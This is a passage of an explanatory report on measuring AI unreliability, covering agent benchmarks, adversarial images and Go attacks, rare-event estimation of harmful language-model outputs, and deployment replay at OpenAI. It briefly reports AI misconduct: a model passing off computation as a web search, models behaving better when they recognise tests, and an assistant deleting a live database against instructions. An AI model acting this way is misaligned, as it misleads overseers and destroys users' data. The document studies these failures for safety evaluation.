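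The cause is rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, $(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A server handles several users' requests together as a batch, and its software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. One user's result therefore depends on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one has the higher probability.

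Thinking Machines rewrote the operations that add up long lists of numbers so that they add in the same order for every batch size. All 1,000 texts were then identical. The new code was slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, although the company had not put much work into making the code fast.

The weights were the same before and after the fix, so this instability did not come from the difficulty of learning. The fix does not make answers more accurate. A model that gets a question wrong will get it wrong every time it is given the same prompt, and a trivial change to the prompt can still change the answer.

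### The Princeton study of agents

The most detailed measurements of instability concern *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as web browsers and databases. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 on two benchmarks. They used 165 GAIA questions, which require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. They also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, which simulates a customer service desk, and excluded the other 24 because earlier work had found errors in them.

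| Dimension | What the researchers did | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times, at temperature zero where possible | Same outcome; similar actions; similar order of actions; similar cost |
| Robustness | Reworded each task five ways, made tools fail, changed data formats | Accuracy kept under each of the three changes |
| Predictability | Asked the agent to rate its confidence after each task | Match between confidence and success rate; higher confidence for successes than failures; a score that combines both |
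| Safety | Had another language model look for broken rules | Share of tasks with no violation; severity of violations |

*Outcome consistency* is the score $(2p-1)^2$ for a task that the agent solves in a share $p$ of runs. It equals $1 - \frac{p(1-p)}{1/4}$, where $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the results and 1/4 is the largest possible variance. A task solved 8 times in 10 scores $(1.6-1)^2=0.36$. The agent's overall score is the average over all tasks. An early version of the study used a different estimate of the variance, which gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results. Readers noticed the mistake and the final version corrects it, so the early figures for this metric are not comparable with the final ones.

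Another common measure is the probability of succeeding $k$ times in a row. At a success rate of 80%, the probability of eight successes in a row is $0.8^8$, or about 17%. *AgentWorld* (2026), a system for testing agents, gives only 2.2% for an agent with 8 successes in 10 runs, because just one of the 45 possible groups of eight runs contains no failure. This method is right on average, but ten runs are too few for a reliable estimate. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would get an estimate of 100% about one time in nine, and an estimate of 2.2% or less more than half the time.

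On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, models' average accuracy on two benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA, ranges from 17% to 80%. Their overall reliability scores, which average consistency, predictability and robustness, range only from 0.69 to 0.87. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, while reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, two of the newest models tested, were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

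The contrast is partly due to the scale, since even the weakest agent scores 0.69 for reliability, which leaves less room to improve. The best accuracy score covers 76% of the distance between the worst score and a perfect one, compared with 58% for reliability. Reliability still lags by this measure, but by less than in the raw scores.

### Rewording and tool faults

To test sensitivity to wording, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and incomplete sentences. The score is the accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by the accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. At 0.76, an agent that solves 50 of 100 tasks as originally worded solves 38 after rewording.

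Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench when the tasks were reworded, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The airline tasks in τ-bench allow few valid actions, so a model that slightly misreads a request often takes the same action anyway. GAIA involves searching the open web, where a slight misreading can send the whole search in the wrong direction.

Tool faults did much less damage. Twelve of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 when tools failed, but only two did so when the wording changed. The researchers find this counterintuitive, but the fault test was fairly mild. It triggered a fault in 20% of calls and then retried automatically up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The chance that all three retries fail is

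$$0.7\times0.5\times0.3=0.105,$$

so only about 2% of calls ended in a failure that the agent had to deal with. An agent that made 20 calls had about a 35% chance of meeting one.

A ratio of two averages can also hide changes in individual tasks. Suppose an agent solves tasks 1 to 8 of ten with the original wording, and tasks 3 to 10 after rewording. Its accuracy is 80% both times, so its robustness score is 1, but four of the ten results have changed. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by counting the tasks that change from consistently solved to not consistently solved, and the reverse.

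### Later results and criticism of the metrics

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applied four of the Princeton metrics to five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The agents reproduced the results of published research from its code and data in 93% of runs, and the most accurate agent was also the most consistent. Accuracy this high guarantees some consistency, which partly explains the apparent conflict with the Princeton finding. If average accuracy is $a$, outcome consistency cannot be below $(2a-1)^2$, which is 0.74 at 93%. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but point out that agents are far from perfect on many realistic tasks.

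These agents were highly accurate but unpredictable. Their stated confidence averaged only 32% and separated successes from failures no better than random guessing, so although most answers were correct, users could not tell which ones to check.

In *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, the data company Toloka tested 18 models on routine business tasks. The best model, GPT-5.5, succeeded in all five runs on 52% of the tasks, and its score rose to only about 60% under the most generous scoring method. Inconsistency therefore seems to explain only a small part of the shortfall. The model probably could not do most of the tasks it missed, or could do them only rarely.

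Small test sets make it hard to compare agents. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cites evidence that small reported improvements can be about as large as the noise in the evaluation. If an agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others, an accuracy of 80% measured on 26 tasks has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Adding tasks would reduce this error, but repeating the same ones would not. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) therefore separates the variation between tasks from the variation between runs. It also discards runs that failed because of a fault in the test equipment, such as a crashed server.

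Other researchers object to averaging. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses metrics from the Princeton study but keeps them separate, and proposes setting minimum acceptable results before testing. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports the worst run and the average of the worst fifth of runs. If nine runs score 1 and one scores 0, the overall average is 0.9 but the worst fifth averages 0.5.

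Another weakness of the safety scores, which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge, is that they depend on a language model's judgement. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) warns that a judge's raw rate of agreement with people can mislead. If 68% of cases are harmless, a judge that labels every case harmless agrees with people 68% of the time without detecting any of the harmful cases.

### Images altered to cause errors

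An *adversarial* input is one altered to cause an error. In the standard test for image classifiers, a program searches for a change to each picture that makes the classifier mislabel it, changing each colour value by at most 8/255, about 3% of its range. People can usually still recognise the picture. *Robust accuracy* is the share of pictures that the classifier still labels correctly. The main defence is *adversarial training*, which searches for such changes during training and teaches the network to label the altered pictures correctly.

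RobustBench, a public leaderboard, gives these figures for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 categories:

| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training from 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, best listed | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100, best listed | 75.2% | 42.7% |

The best CIFAR-10 classifier was trained with 300 million extra synthetic images, but altering the pictures still changes its label from right to wrong for about 20 in every 100. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports robust accuracies of 26% to 64% for classifiers designed to be robust on ImageNet, where the photographs are larger and the changes are half as big.

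These figures are upper limits, because a failed attack does not prove that no harmful change exists. One defence's score on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard fell from 71.3% to 64.2% when evaluators added another attack, and a second defence's score fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. Verifiers' proofs give lower limits. Neither limit is a failure rate for ordinary use, where there may be nobody searching for the worst change.

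### Go programs that lose to strange play

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a leading Go program, at superhuman settings. The opponent was not good at Go but won by luring KataGo into serious blunders, and human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help. The weakness involved groups of stones that form a ring. Go should be a favourable case for robustness, because the best programs play far better than any human and an opponent can only make legal moves.

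Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had added positions with ring-shaped groups to the training games, after which the program stopped losing to the original opponent. Tseng and colleagues then trained new opponents. One, trained with 6% of the computing power used to train KataGo, won 91% of games with an entirely different trick. Another used a larger ring and won 56% of games against a version from May 2024, even when KataGo examined about 65,000 positions per move.

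The second defence was nine rounds in which KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other. KataGo learned to beat each attacker from these rounds in more than 95% of games. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of KataGo's computing power, won 81% of games at a moderate search setting. More search helped KataGo, but at 65,000 positions per move the final attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% of games.

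The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, but ring attacks beat that too. Tseng and colleagues suspect that this weakness comes from *self-play*, in which a program learns mainly from games against itself and so seldom faces an opponent that plays differently. Human amateurs easily learn to defend against the attack once someone explains it.

### Telling an instability from a hardness limit

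A hardness limit may appear as consistent failure. An agent that has to decrypt messages without the key, for example, will fail every time, so its outcome consistency will be a perfect 1. An agent that solves a complicated task 8 times in 10 can clearly do the task. *TRACE* (2026) describes the gap between tasks solved at least once and tasks solved every time as competence that a model has but cannot apply reliably. Consistent failure is therefore a better reason to suspect hardness than inconsistency is, although a missing fact can also make an agent fail every time.

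Four questions help to separate the two. The table applies them to the failures above and, for comparison, to learning parity by gradient descent.

| Failure | Is an efficient method known? | Does it shrink with effort? | Does it grow with problem size as theory predicts? | Does the same network succeed on an equivalent input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different texts from one prompt | Yes, a fixed order of addition | Yes, to zero | No prediction | Yes |
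| Errors after rewording | Often | In some models | No clear link with difficulty | Yes |
| Errors on altered pictures | No exact algorithm | Yes, but not to zero | No prediction | Yes, on the unaltered picture |
| Blunders over rings in Go | Yes | Partly | Not tested | Yes, on rings it has trained against |
| Parity of random bits | Yes, from individual examples | Only with different data or a different method | Yes | No |

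*Is an efficient method known?* A short program can trace a ring of stones in Go and count the empty points next to it, so the difficulty of computing this information does not explain KataGo's blunders, even though Robson proved in 1983 that perfect play under Japanese rules takes exponential time as boards grow. The method must work from the same data as the network, because some functions, such as secure ciphers, are quick to compute with a key but not to learn from examples. If no such method is known, one may still exist, as the faster 3-SAT algorithms of 2026 showed.

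*Does the failure shrink with more data, more computing power or a different training method?* Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% in 2018 to 74% about six years later, so 44% was not a fundamental limit, though there could still be a higher one. If 5% of a system's inputs are hard yes-or-no questions that it can only guess, its error rate may fall for years and then stop at 2.5%. If a failure does not shrink, the training method may be the problem. Networks that made no progress on parity learned it once their training included the intermediate steps. It is therefore important to try different methods as well as more data and computing power.

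In the experiments on parity, the failure grew with problem size as theory predicts. Researchers can test other tasks by making versions of increasing size and measuring how much training a network needs to reach the same accuracy on each. But results from a limited range of sizes can be misleading. For every size $n$ from 2 to 58, an algorithm that takes $n^{10}$ steps is slower than one that takes $2^n$ steps, even though only the first is efficient in theory.

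Success rates can also fall exponentially with task length when every step is easy. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never corrects a mistake, completes 100 steps without error 37% of the time and 200 steps 13% of the time. Testing the steps separately would show that each one is easy. In the Princeton study, robustness had no clear relationship with GAIA's difficulty levels, which suggests that sensitivity to wording and faults is largely separate from task difficulty. But those levels reflect the number of steps and tools a question needs, not problem size as hardness theorems define it.

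Often the most informative test is whether the same network succeeds on an equivalent input. If a model reliably solves a task in one wording, training has already found weights that can do it, so a failure in another wording does not mean that such weights are too hard to find. The test needs several runs, because a single success on a yes-or-no question may be a guess. Someone also needs to check that the two inputs are equivalent, because careless rewording can make instructions ambiguous, which *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* treats as a separate cause of failure. Sometimes recognising the equivalence is itself the hard part. For example, a question and its encrypted form are equivalent to anyone with the key, but a model without the key can answer only the unencrypted question.

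Success on the original input is weakest as evidence against hardness when the altered inputs are adversarial. To be robust, a classifier must correctly label a photograph and every slightly altered version of it. Theorists have constructed tasks in which ordinary accuracy is easy to learn and robustness is not, so a correct label on the original photograph does not rule out hardness. The steady gains on CIFAR-10 and the ease with which people handle altered pictures suggest that better methods can still help, but no experiment so far shows how much.

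## Estimating how often a network will fail in use

Experiments with reworded tasks and altered pictures show how networks can fail, but a bank also needs to know how often its cheque reader will misread the cheques that customers send. The bank can estimate this directly by running the network on a random sample of those cheques and counting the errors. For rare failures, this takes millions of trials. Researchers have developed methods that need far fewer, but each relies on an extra assumption about the failures or about future use.

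### What a clean test proves

Suppose a network fails on a share $p$ of its inputs, and a tester runs it on $n$ inputs drawn independently at random. The probability that every run succeeds is

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn}.$$

A network that fails with probability $p=3/n$ on each trial has about an $e^{-3}$, or 5%, chance of passing $n$ independent trials without a failure. A network with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. If the tester sees no failures, $3/n$ is therefore an upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one failure.

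Such low rates matter for widely used systems. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure happens over 2,500 times a day.

The bound applies only to the *operational profile* (the probability distribution of inputs in use) that the tester sampled. Suppose a bank's customers correct one cheque in 100,000, and the bank's cheque reader misreads every corrected cheque and no others. A test of 30,000 cheques will probably find no errors, which gives a true bound of one error in 10,000 cheques. If the bank then takes over a rival whose customers correct one cheque in 100, the same reader will misread 1% of the rival's cheques, a hundred times the bound.

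The trials also have to be independent, so running 1,000 questions 3,000 times each does not count as three million trials. If the developer later changes the weights, the instructions or the tools, the old trials may no longer apply.

### Testing the suspicious inputs more often

*Importance sampling* tests suspicious inputs more often than they occur in use, then corrects for having done so. Let $P(z)$ be the probability of an input $z$ in use and $Q(z)$ its probability in the test. Each failure counts as $P(z)/Q(z)$ instead of 1, so the estimate from $n$ trials is

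$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}f(z_i)\,\frac{P(z_i)}{Q(z_i)},$$

where $f(z_i)$ is 1 if the network fails on input $z_i$ and 0 if it succeeds.

For example, suppose one input in 10,000 contains a particular fraction, and the network fails on half of those inputs and on no others. Its failure rate is then one in 20,000. A tester who puts the fraction in half of the test inputs makes it 5,000 times as common as it is in use, so each failure counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. About 250 of 1,000 trials fail, which gives an estimate of about one in 20,000. Plain sampling would need nearly seven million trials to be as precise.

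This estimate is unbiased, or right on average over many repetitions, if every input on which the network fails has some chance of being tested. A single estimate can still be badly wrong if the tester has overlooked a kind of failure. Suppose the network also fails on one ordinary input in 10,000. The 1,000 trials include only about 500 ordinary inputs, so 95% of the time they contain no such failure, and the estimate is about a third of the true rate. In most of the remaining cases they contain exactly one, which counts as 2 and makes the estimate about 14 times the true rate.

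In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to language models that solve school arithmetic problems. "Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or one failure in 100,000. The researchers wrote nine problem templates and varied the names and numbers to get about 100,000 problems from each. Three small models answered each problem several times, and the most common answer was treated as final.

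The failures clustered on a few inputs. One template asks how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue, and about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures on it occurred when the blue fraction was 2/7. To find such values, Kim and colleagues used the *cross-entropy method*. A program first picks names and numbers uniformly at random. After each round, it raises the probability of the values that appeared in failed problems. After ten rounds, the test consists largely of problems the model is likely to get wrong, mixed with some from the original distribution to keep the importance weights from becoming too large.

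On a template about fish, with a vote over 16 answers, the estimated failure rates were 0.0254% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.0328% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.0614% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. None is close to 99.999% reliability. An ordinary test of 1,000 problems would probably find at most one failure for each model, even though Qwen2.5-Math-7B fails 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss-20b.

The saving in trials depends on how concentrated the failures are. The largest saving was 156-fold, on a template where Gemini kept getting $35\times43$ wrong. On another template, where the same model failed on 2.59% of problems, the failures were more spread out and the method saved almost no trials.

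On some templates, a model had no failures in a million trials. For these, Kim and colleagues report a range from 0 to 5.3 failures per million, whereas the rule above gives an upper bound of 3. Their bound is higher because they use a two-sided 99% confidence interval, which leaves a 0.5% chance of error at the upper end, and $e^{-5.3}$ is about 0.5%. Either bound is enough to show five nines for such a template.

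Kim and colleagues could check their method because they had computed reference failure rates from a very large number of resampled answers. They report savings only for settings where the 99% intervals contained the reference rate about 99% of the time. An engineer without a reference rate cannot make this check, and so cannot be sure that the search has found all the important failures.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

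Importance sampling needs a test distribution under which failures are common. Nested rare-event simulation instead reaches the failure through a series of milder events. It requires a score that measures how close each response is to failure.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues used this approach in a system called RareTrap, described in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026). One failure they studied is a response of at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing power. RareTrap first sends the model 1,000 random prompts and keeps the tenth that produced the longest responses. The shortest response in this group sets the first threshold. To get back to 1,000 prompts, RareTrap makes small random changes to the kept prompts and accepts a change only if the new response is still above the threshold. The rules for accepting changes also preserve the relative probabilities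 of the prompts. RareTrap then keeps the top tenth of the new set and repeats the process until many responses reach 20,000 tokens.

If each stage keeps a share $p_0$, there are $m$ stages in all, and $n_F$ of the last $N$ responses count as failures, the estimated failure rate is

$$p=p_0^{\,m-1}\times\frac{n_F}{N}.$$

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and the last stage used the 20,000-token limit itself. With $p_0=0.1$, four stages and 335 failures among the last 1,000 responses, the estimate is

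$$0.1^3\times\frac{335}{1000}=0.000335,$$

or about one in 3,000. This took 3,700 evaluations. Plain sampling with the same number would find only about one failure, which is too few for a useful estimate.

Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models and two commercial ones, and measured how often the open-weight models started repeating themselves. On the same distribution of prompts, the probability that an open-weight model gave an over-long response ranged from about 0.1% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning.

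These figures depend heavily on the prompts, which no user wrote. The program draws 200 random numbers and converts them into a string of 40 tokens, using a second language model's numerical representation of its vocabulary. Replacing that second model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe the results as controlled reference measures, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. A fixed set of artificial prompts is still useful for comparing models.

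They also checked the method against plain sampling, but only for events common enough for plain sampling to work. The estimates agreed, but those for much rarer events remain untested, and errors can build up over the additional stages they need.

### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

Because a language model usually picks its tokens at random, it may refuse a harmful request thousands of times and then comply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 plainly worded harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it picked tokens at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

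To measure these small probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe copy of each model by adding a pattern to its internal activity that makes refusal less likely. They sampled answers from this copy and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. If the copy gives an answer with probability 1 in 100 and the original with probability 1 in 100,000, the answer counts as 1/1,000. This method matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

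The copy has to produce all the main kinds of harmful answer that the original would. If it produces mostly one kind, the estimate will usually be too low. To address this, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the copy to make the event more likely while limiting how far it departs from the original. They tested the method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as one in a billion. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the computation used for training. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events this rare were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, averaged over events. The models were small, and the researchers chose events that were easy to verify,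 so the results may not carry over to harmful behaviour in a large model.

Liu and colleagues do not need an altered copy. Their program generates many answers side by side and pauses them at intervals. Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished answers seem likely to become harmful. The program copies these until there are 500, and thins out the other 990 to 500. The 10 answers represented 1% of the probability, so each of their 500 copies gets a weight of 0.002%, which keeps their total at 1%. The final estimate is the total weight of the harmful answers. It is unbiased even if the program predicts poorly which answers will become harmful, although poor predictions make it less precise. Since every token comes from the original model, the same samples also give an unbiased estimate if someone later changes the definition of harm.

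All these results concern one prompt at a time, and small changes in wording can greatly change the risk. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4, asked how to spread xenophobic attitudes, would give a harmful answer about one time in a million. The worst of 25 ordinary rewordings raised the estimate to 19%. An estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to a system's overall failure rate, which is an average over all the wordings that users choose. If 99% of users choose a wording with a risk of one in a million and 1% choose one with a risk of 19%, the overall risk is about 0.2%, almost all of it from the second group.

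### Rare answers over a distribution of prompts

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the opposite case, in which the prompt is random and the model always gives its most probable answer. They estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction, using transformers with one, two or four layers and eight simple distributions of prompts with independently drawn tokens. They ran each model on about four billion prompts to find the true probabilities, chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and then gave each estimation method only about 65,000 runs. With so few runs, plain sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero, which cannot distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

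One approach was importance sampling, which used a program to search for prompts likely to produce the token. The other, *activation extrapolation*, records the network's internal activity on ordinary prompts and splits each record into two parts. It then combines the first part of every record with the second part of every other and counts how many combinations would produce the token. With 65,000 records, this gives over four billion combinations, without the need to find any prompt likely to produce the token. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently, which may not be true.

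Importance sampling was generally more accurate, but it fails if the search finds no prompt that produces the token. A dangerous behaviour with a well-hidden trigger would then get a falsely reassuring estimate of zero. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), importance sampling often failed in this way for the rarest tokens, while activation extrapolation tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches rare internal states in stages, much as RareTrap does with prompts. It was usually the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, activation extrapolation could do better because it tended to err on the high side. The right choice therefore depends on whether a missed danger or a false alarm would be worse.

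### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

A developer may be able to test only 1,000 queries of a kind that users will send 100,000 times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the smaller set of queries to forecast failures in the larger one. They measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. These probabilities are informative even when no answer in the test is harmful, because some queries are more likely than others to produce harm.

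Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. It indicates roughly how dangerous the worst of $n$ queries will be. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions

$$-\log\big(-\log Q(n)\big)$$

rises in a straight line with $\log n$ once $n$ is large. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend it.

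In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the exponent of the probability by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 has one of $10^{-5}$. The factor is then 6/5, or 1.2. Dividing by 1.2 again gives an exponent of about −4.2 for 10,000 queries, and dividing once more gives about −3.5 for 100,000, which is a forecast probability of about one in 3,000 for the worst query.

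A set of queries can be risky even if each one carries little risk. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, up to almost 1,000 times as many. To limit computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time.

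Across all the settings, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If 72% of forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. In a smaller test for useful instructions in any wording, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5.

The method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when that distribution changes, for example because attackers learn which requests work. They also did not test forecasts for millions or billions of queries, because checking them would cost too much.

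### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has a more direct way to test a new model on the operational profile, because it can use conversations that people have had with the previous model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method. A program cuts off a random conversation after one of the user's messages, and the new model writes the next reply. Other language models, acting as graders, check the reply for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool. The share of replies with each behaviour is the forecast for the new model. After the release, the same graders check real conversations to see whether the forecast was right.

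The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its final forecasts after the release but before looking at the results.

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts, was right in 7 of the 13. The cases come from three releases, and the simulation was right in all four that concern GPT-5.4. When dishonest and other misaligned behaviour was included, it was right for 84% of large changes.

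OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would be about 7 or 15. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. The worst for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 21 times as high, at 35.2. The previous model's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted that the rate would fall sharply, but it tripled.

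Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the replay software and the live service. Many of these errors remained when they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations, even though the conversations now matched. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the live service, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

Replay also has to do better than assuming that every rate will stay the same as under the previous model, which takes much less work. For GPT-5.4 it was no better overall. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer for 8. Replay is therefore most useful when behaviour changes a lot, but developers don't know in advance when that will happen.

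OpenAI says that its experiments could not measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The search for new kinds of misbehaviour was less sensitive because it relied on finding at least ten examples. With 700,000 conversations, this gives a threshold of about one in 35,000. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in a million replays. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to cause trouble and correcting for this afterwards, which would be importance sampling with real users' messages.

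Replaying an agent is harder because it may edit files or send network requests, and an untested model could do real damage. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools and gave it access to the original files and records of earlier tool responses. A third model did hardly better than chance at distinguishing real sessions from simulated ones.

### What the estimates assume

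The methods estimate different quantities, so their results are not interchangeable.

| Method | What it estimates | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Failure rate on the sampled profile | Use will match the sample |
| Importance sampling over inputs | Failure rate over a known distribution of inputs | The search finds the main groups of failures |
| Nested simulation (RareTrap) | Failure rate over artificial prompts | A score shows how close a response is to failure |
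| Altered copies of a model | Failure rate for one prompt | The copy produces all the main kinds of failure |
| Activation extrapolation | Failure rate over a known distribution of prompts | Two parts of the internal activity vary independently |
| Extreme-value forecasts | Risk from the worst of many queries | The trend in the test continues, and queries stay similar |
| Replay of conversations | Failure rates for the next model | Users behave as before, and the replay matches the live service |

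*Shifted use* affects all of them except RareTrap, whose prompts never represented real use. With importance sampling, a tester who can describe the shift can replace $P(z)$ in the formula with the new profile and get a new estimate without new trials, provided the test included enough of the inputs that have become common. Replay can follow gradual shifts if the developer uses recent conversations. But a new model with new abilities may attract requests that nobody sent to the old one, and Williams and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence about such large changes.

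A judge's errors matter more as failures become rarer. Suppose a network fails once in a million replies and a judge wrongly flags one good reply in 10,000. Of every 101 flagged replies, about 100 are false alarms, and the estimated failure rate is about 100 times too high. A judge that misses failures makes the estimate too low. If it catches only half of them, $n$ trials without a flag give an upper bound on the failure rate of $6/n$ instead of $3/n$.

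Some of the studies avoid this problem because a program can recognise the failure exactly, by checking arithmetic against known answers or, in RareTrap, by counting tokens. Recognising harmfulness or dishonesty requires a judge. Altered copies help here because they readily produce many flagged answers, which people can then read. In OpenAI's study the same graders measured both the forecast and the outcome, so the median error of 1.5 shows how well two sets of gradings agreed, not how close either was to the true rate. Some of the graders also read the model's written reasoning, and they would miss deception that did not appear there.

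*Models that recognise tests* may behave better during them, in which case a larger test gives only a more precise estimate of how the models behave in tests. Importance sampling does not help, because weighting the results gives an estimate of the original model's behaviour on the same recognisable prompts. Replay does much better because its prompts come from real users. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations were tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of conversations from each group of standard tests.

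However, replay cannot measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. To study rarer ones, testers usually have to write prompts designed to provoke them, and models can often recognise such prompts as tests. The estimates are therefore least trustworthy for rare, serious failures by models that might behave differently when tested.

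## Managing the risk that remains

Failure estimates matter most when someone has to decide whether to use a system. A phone company, for example, might want a language-model agent to handle a million customer conversations a year. The agent could look up accounts, issue refunds and change customers' records. The company has to work out what could go wrong, how much safeguards would help, and whether it can accept the risk that remains.

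### From hazards to expected losses

A useful start for the list of hazards is the set of customer-service tests by Rabanser and colleagues, which covered wrong charges or refunds, unauthorised changes, skipped identity checks and customers who got round a policy. Wrong amounts were the most common violation, and severe violations were rare. Rabanser and colleagues also mention a real incident in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

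*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* estimates risk by multiplying the probability of a violation by its expected severity. For several kinds of failure, the total expected loss per year is

$$R=\sum_i n_i s_i,$$

where $n_i$ is the expected number of failures of kind $i$ in a year and $s_i$ is the average loss from each. With invented figures, the phone company's list might look like this:

| Failure | Times a year | Loss each time | Expected loss a year |
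|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund | 5,000 | €40 | €200,000 |
| Unwanted change to a record | 500 | €100 | €50,000 |
| Impostor takes over an account | 10 | €20,000 | €200,000 |
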